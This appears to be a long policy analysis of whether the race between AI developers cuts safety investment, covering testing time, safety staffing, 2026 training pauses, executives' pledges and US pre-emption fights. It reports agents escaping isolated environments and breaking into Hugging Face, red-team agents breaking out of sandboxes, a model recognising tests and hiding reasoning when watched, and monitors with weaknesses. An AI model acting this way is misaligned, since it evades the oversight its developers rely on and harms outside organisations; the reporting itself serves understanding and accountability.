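There is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but the cause is unclear. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman and staff forced the board to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to get it more chips. An internal power struggle like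 this could have left the team short of compute even if OpenAI had had no competitors. However, another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Competition is more directly linked to testing time. After DeepSeek's R1 model startled investors in January 2025, Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This was racing in the strict sense, although releasing a model earlier does not necessarily mean testing it less.

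In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

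The Washington Post had also reported, in July 2024, employees' claims that OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet its launch date of 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A spokesperson denied the company had cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The number of days spent testing each release is an imperfect measure of effort. Automation lets developers run more tests in a day. Release sizes also differ, and a developer that tests six small updates for two weeks each spends about as long on testing as one that tests a single large model for three months. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, such as the ones GPT-4's testers found late.

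Developers have also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. TechCrunch covered three cases in 2025:

| Model | Released | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | about three weeks later | Google called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | none | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | about six weeks later | an adviser to xAI said it had tested for dangerous capabilities |

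When a developer's report is missing, customers and competitors cannot check whether it ran the tests. Competitors may assume that it skipped them, though a missing report does not prove this.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, allows it to relax those requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, paraphrases this as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. Her paraphrase leaves out the conditions, which include announcing the change publicly and first judging that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI expects competitors' behaviour to affect its own precautions, but not that it has ever lowered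 them for this reason.

Time spent on testing is a good measure of safety only if the tests work. Rodriguez reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Another month of the same tests might have left them just as unsure.

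### What former employees say

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have publicly criticized the company on leaving. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in 2024 that he had gradually lost trust in its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. That August he told Fortune that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo's count is one of the few public figures on safety staffing at any developer, but it depends on his judgement of who worked on AGI safety and excludes people working on the safety of existing products.

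More departures and reorganisations followed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 because he thought his research would have more impact outside OpenAI. In February 2026 the company confirmed it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history on a personal blog. The blog calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but Altman had described its job as keeping the company's culture and work true to its mission, so its disbanding is weak evidence about technical research.

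David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in late 2026 after more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he accuses OpenAI of fixing problems only after they appear. He contrasts this with nuclear engineering and aviation, where several independent protections keep a single error from causing a disaster. He criticises OpenAI's method more than its budget, since a company could spend heavily on safety and still act too late.

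These accounts come from people who knew the work first-hand, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. When Leike resigned, Carroll Wainwright, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that no one had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe and beneficial (Fortune, 2024). Resignations also don't necessarily reduce the industry's total safety work, because researchers can move to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

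### More resources for safety in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its agents when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI interrupted part of its training and, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), shifted resources towards safety. It also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. Software reads each model's reasoning, checks its internal state for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI stops the run if staff cannot clear the case within about 30 minutes.

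The monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. This is a different 20% from the one promised in 2023, which referred to everything OpenAI had secured. The cost as a share of the company's total compute is:

20% × monitored inference ÷ total compute

Monitoring adds 2% to OpenAI's total compute use if the monitored inference accounts for a tenth of that total, and 10% if it accounts for half. OpenAI has not disclosed which share is closer.

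Restricting a dangerous model does not automatically move its compute into safety work. In August OpenAI confined Astra to more secure systems because it might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% while those for other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much as the Astra class:

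0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9

Astra-class models had about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the drop was small because compute remains valuable under new controls and shifts to other uses. Some of that other work may have been safety research, but the figures don't list it separately.

OpenAI also says it has moved safety work earlier in development and now demands stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. The company now also writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The added time is an investment in safety, but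 OpenAI does not give a number of days to compare with the earlier press reports.

Anthropic announced its own shift on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to safety, security, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and begun training sensitive models on isolated clusters. If the company had 5,000 employees, for illustration, moving 150 of them would raise the share working on safety by three percentage points, though the move would matter more if they were among its best model builders.

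OpenAI said it was responding to its own accident and to Astra's test results. Anthropic was moving the staff during a delay to its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training the model. No federal law required either company's change, but Amodei was asking Congress for one, and a company that visibly restrains itself is a more credible advocate for regulation.

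Competitors' behaviour does not explain OpenAI's decision well. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta. OpenAI therefore invested more in safety while at least two competitors did not slow down, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always reduces investment in safety. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

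### Independent ratings and China's developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an index of developers' safety practices. A panel of outside experts grades each company on published documents and its answers to a survey. The two editions of 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Developer | Country | July 2025 | December 2025 |
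|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C− | C |
| xAI | United States | D | D |
| Meta | United States | D | D |
| Z.ai | China | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D |
| Alibaba | China | not graded | D− |

No grade fell between July and December, despite intense competition. But the institute changed some criteria between editions, and a company can improve its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The grades also predate the accidents and reforms of 2026. In both editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

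Scores differ as much among American developers as between countries. Meta and xAI, both well funded, scored much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic. The institute cautioned that its criteria include practices that are less common among Chinese companies, such as information sharing and whistleblower protection. It also noted that companies in China rely less on self-regulation because the government already regulates AI.

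Chinese law requires companies to assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator before launch. Competition cannot easily erode this work, because a company that skips it is not allowed to operate. But the required tests mainly cover illegal or politically sensitive content, not loss of control or help with weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments that address wider risks and include testing models by attacking them and setting up safety teams. The companies have not published comparable figures for the staff or compute involved.

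DeepSeek published some safety test results in the version of its R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's safety as moderate without a filter, comparable to GPT-4o's, and higher with one. Anyone who downloads the open weights can run the model without the filter. Later that month, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center has an interest in showing American models to be safer, but the gap is very large.

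None of this shows how Chinese developers respond when competition tightens. In September 2026 the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether China would slow down too, with Zhipu and Moonshot still "turning the crank". A company short of chips has a strong reason to use the ones it has to improve capability, but it can also adopt safety methods that others publish, as it does with their training methods.

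### Why the cause is hard to establish

Frontier developers are spending more on almost everything, so a developer can truthfully announce record safety spending while the share going to safety falls. Companies also define safety differently. Anthropic's transfers combine safety with security and compliance, and OpenAI's monitoring protects its own systems as well as the public. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could report a higher safety share just by counting more of this work as safety.

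Accidents make it harder still to isolate the effect of competition. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, sees OpenAI and Anthropic in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Their plans to sell shares added to the pressure for speed. But in the same months, which followed the Hugging Face attack, warnings from researchers and evidence of misuse were pushing the companies towards caution. An increase in safety work during that period reflects all these pressures combined.

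If racing helped cause the accident, the later increase in safety investment may hide an earlier cut. A developer that neglects safety, has an accident and then spends heavily on repairs will show rising investment just when competition is strongest. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI reacts to failures is consistent with this pattern, but also with the simpler explanation that OpenAI learned of a danger it had not foreseen.

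A better test would use a competitor's surprise release, such as DeepSeek's R1. If hours of safety testing per model then fell at the developers that lost the most customers and stayed the same at the others, competition would be the most likely cause. The test would need monthly records from several companies that use the same definitions. It would also work best if the release hardly affected some developers, but few at the frontier could ignore a strong new model.

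### The "race to the top"

Anthropic argues that competition can raise safety standards through a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that a responsible practice is feasible and then uses market forces to spread it. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

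AI developers have sometimes made safety commitments similar to ones a competitor had already made. Anthropic published a policy linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. But the companies may not have been responding only to each other, since governments and outside researchers were also pressing for such policies in 2023, and the 2026 commitments came shortly after the Hugging Face attack.

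Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus as showing a company afraid of losing to its rivals, objects that by building ever more capable models, Anthropic encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to hurry towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also argues that a company can set an example from second place, which would weaken Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. A company far behind might struggle to recruit the people whose choices Amodei relies on, but a company in second place would still be close to the frontier.

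Mowshowitz's smaller doubt about the recruiting mechanism is that applicants who know Anthropic values a practice may cite it to get the job. That would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to talented people. He generally likes the effect anyway.

The mechanism can work only for practices that applicants, customers or journalists can see. A published policy is easier to notice and copy than the share of compute that a safety team receives. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators are getting less than employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Competition may have led companies to promise this access faster than they provided it.

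## Can an AI developer pause while its rivals continue?

A developer that pauses stops training, using or releasing a model for a stated time or until it meets some condition. A developer that paces itself deliberately slows the growth of its models' capabilities without stopping. Either choice gives competitors time to catch up or pull ahead, and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic allow for this. Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026.

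### Promises that depend on rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that a safeguard prevents less harm once the same danger is available elsewhere. If OpenAI's model refuses to help with a cyberattack but an equally capable rival model will help, the attacker can switch models. If OpenAI relaxes its requirements, it must still keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

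Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

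OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic's obligation to stop depends on the size of its lead, so its policy lets it continue even if every competitor is just as careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least care when the race is close, which is also when Anthropic has the least obligation to stop.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter that is highly critical of the company, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

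### What stopped in 2026

Three of the six pauses in the table came after AI agents got past the limits of their test or training environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems.

| Developer | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Release of other Claude models | February to June | Dangerous hacking ability | A large part of a lead of several months |
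| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays", no figure |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Release of new models | Several weeks, reported 31 August | Followed break-ins during its tests | None given |
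| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Service to customers | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | No end date announced | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None given |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, product releases | At least six weeks, November to January | No incident; stronger security and alignment | "Very substantial", no figure |

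OpenAI initially paused more work than the two-week entry in the table suggests. Immediately after the July attack, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the largest run had restarted and that Astra would soon be available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

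In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training.

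The evidence for two of the less documented cases comes from short reports. Reuters described the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and Anthropic disclosed its halted tests and training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Unlike the three earlier pauses in training, Anthropic's winter delay did not follow an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company had not even had a credible worry that one had occurred. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, from November to January. It wants better protection against theft of the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. If this work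 is not good enough by January, Anthropic plans to wait longer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse more reliably.

### What the companies' leaders have committed to

In September 2026, AI companies faced pressure to slow down from inside as well as outside. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

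In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside frontier developers, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving evaluators access, and OpenAI then promised the same. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", but neither he nor Amodei specified a pace. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies continued to release advanced models.

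Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, is more specific. It proposes five elements for a federal law covering developers at or near the frontier:

- They would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- A government agency or licensed outside body would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
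- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- The authorities could stop the training or use of models whose safeguards did not match their capabilities.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead.

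The essay therefore commits Anthropic to the delay in pretraining and the 14-day trial, and commits Amodei personally to making the law one of his top priorities. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion.

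A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and wants every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

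OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for these thresholds, alongside other tests. The software splits a text into pieces and multiplies together the probabilities the model gives to each correct next piece. Then:

perplexity = (probability of the whole text)^(−1 ÷ number of pieces)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. The result depends on how the software divides the text. If two models both give a text a probability of 2^−3000, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their scores differ by a factor of two:

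1,000 pieces: 2^(3000 ÷ 1000) = 8

1,500 pieces: 2^(3000 ÷ 1500) = 4

According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Using the same text and the same method of calculation would solve this. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A limit based mainly on perplexity could miss those gains.

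The statement's only immediate commitment is that OpenAI will publish its own perplexity over time. It contains no numerical threshold, no timetable and no penalty for a developer that ignores the limits. In November, OpenAI separately promised to respond to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping" its development or deployment, but it judges for itself which risks are unacceptable.

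### How costly were the pauses?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the top American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to 12 months, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article appeared on Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to his proposals. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and six weeks is about a fifth of that. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of its lead.

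The real loss is probably less than six weeks. Smaller research projects continue during a pause, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Chips reserved for a postponed run can also do other work. OpenAI had so little spare capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it could have used any chips freed by a pause to serve paying customers.

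The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. Tech Trenches also points out that on 26 October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its prospectus.

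Anthropic's competitors kept going during its delay. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have started work on them well before the delay, so they are not evidence that it sped up to exploit the pause.

OpenAI's two timed pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. They show that a developer can pause briefly despite competition, but an ordinary technical setback might delay a company for about as long, and customers could keep using OpenAI's products throughout. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, which was a more serious test and, by Amodei's account, an expensive one, but it could continue developing the model while it waited. No frontier developer has stopped all its capability research for months while its rivals continued.

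The incidents also made stopping easier to justify. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI faced legal and political risks if it carried on, and its engineers needed time to repair the systems anyway. A developer with a successful new model and only a theoretical worry has much less reason to stop. Anthropic's winter delay is the closest example of that case, so the decision in January is a useful test.

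### Do the calls for restraint serve the companies?

Some critics think leading AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that favoured it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy without addressing the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

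The rules Anthropic has proposed would spare most small companies. Its June 2026 framework, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold alone would exclude few serious competitors, because 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak reach it in under three days:

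10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

The money thresholds exempt start-ups with small budgets, but the critics are right about new companies trying to reach the frontier. Such a company could easily spend $1 billion on research before earning anything, and it would then carry the same legal burden as Anthropic with far less income.

Tech Trenches finds the timing of Amodei's essay suspicious because it appeared 11 days after Anthropic's stock exchange listing on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion. The newsletter concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic also released models on 22 September and 9 November and published its prospectus in between, so most dates that autumn fell within ten days of a launch or a financial event.

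Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence against it. In October journalists obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Amodei now wants states to be free to go further. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law.

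Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes the November essay but does not expect Anthropic to act on it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the draft is the only federal bill the company has backed. He proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it publicly, which would test the company's sincerity better than another essay.

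The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious. He argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is happening in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. A company can also benefit from a rule that makes people safer, so a waiting period might still work even if Anthropic gains from it.

### What would make a longer pause possible?

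A law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, because every American developer would have to meet the same requirements. Altman and Brockman say they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes their argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Amodei wants Congress to impose such standards, while the OpenAI statement does not explain what governments should do.

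The details decide how much a law would slow anyone down. Suppose a developer finishes a substantially better model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next:

| Waiting period | Days left to use the newest model | Share of the 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 | 88% |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% |
| 90 days | 30 | 25% |

Even a 90-day wait would not cut the speed of research to a quarter, because the developer could keep using its previous model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI was helping with research. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

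Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge models one by one, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They think official approval might just make dangerous development look safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would avoid case-by-case decisions by pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

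Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, he and supporters of a pause disagree mainly about whether others would comply. Better ways to verify compliance would not change his mind if he opposes even a pause that includes everyone relevant.

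Outsiders must also be able to tell whether a developer has stopped. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or can confirm when pretraining begins. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

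Evaluators inside a company could verify a halt in pretraining fairly easily, since a frontier run occupies a very large number of chips for months. The 14-day rule is harder to check because evaluators would need a record of every job that used the new model and would have to decide whether each one served safety or capability research, when many projects serve both. Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

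In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capabilities. They also wanted an international body to inspect the largest projects, and thought that tracking compute and energy use could help. Three years later, developers have not agreed on a limit, and no international body has the power to inspect their projects.

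A private agreement would also have to satisfy competition law. The Sherman Act forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to restrict their output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, they could face a similar challenge.

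The companies have safer ways to cooperate. They can jointly ask Congress for a law, develop common methods for testing models, and ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed agreement. An agreement to publish the same safety tests before a release is easier to defend than one that fixes the release date. But a testing requirement slows a developer only until it passes the tests, so Congress would probably have to order a long industry-wide pause or exempt the companies from competition law.

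## Does the race crowd out public deliberation?

Officials and executives who oppose AI rules often warn that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. Critics reply that this leaves citizens and their representatives no real chance to decide how fast AI should develop. The complaint can mean that politicians use the race as an argument, which researchers can confirm from speeches and documents. It can also mean that the argument changes decisions, which is harder to establish because politicians usually have other reasons for the same choice. Or it can mean that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, whether or not anyone mentions China, which researchers can check by comparing the dates of AI developments and legislation.

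### How politicians use the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China". John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, also warned that America's adversaries would not stop.

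Other objections had nothing to do with China. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought a pause would hold back useful technology. Sam Altman found the letter short on technical detail, and a group of AI ethics researchers thought it distracted from harm that AI was already doing. No developer announced a pause in response, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, that same month. Rivalry between American companies alone could explain this outcome. But the warning about China had some basis, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A six-month pause that China ignored could have used up most of that lead.

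At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), though he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), his four main points were American leadership, the danger of excessive regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs, and he objected that restrictions would unfairly protect established companies. He did not name China in the four points, but elsewhere in the speech he accused unnamed authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The United States then did not sign a joint statement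 that more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025).

The argument became much more explicit in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Two weeks later, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

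Trump's other reasons were that the danger was a hoax and that the government already had enough power over the companies. Someone who believes that could reject a slowdown without considering China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down on their own if their models were that frightening. He also suggested that they feared lawsuits, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump used the race to justify his decision, but he might have made the same decision without it.

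### The campaign against state laws

The argument has been tested longest in the dispute over pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. Since 2025 the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps since December 2025.

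| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Similar provision in an unrelated bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money | State laws remain unless a court strikes them down |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for one national standard | No law |
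| June 2026 | Bipartisan draft with a three-year freeze on state rules for developing AI | Sponsors moved to a new bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat conflicting state laws as pre-empted | Still a proposal |
| November 2026 | Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws | Pending |

Trump's December order begins with the importance of American leadership for security and "dominance across many domains" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Sacks defended the March framework by saying that 50 sets of state rules could "jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

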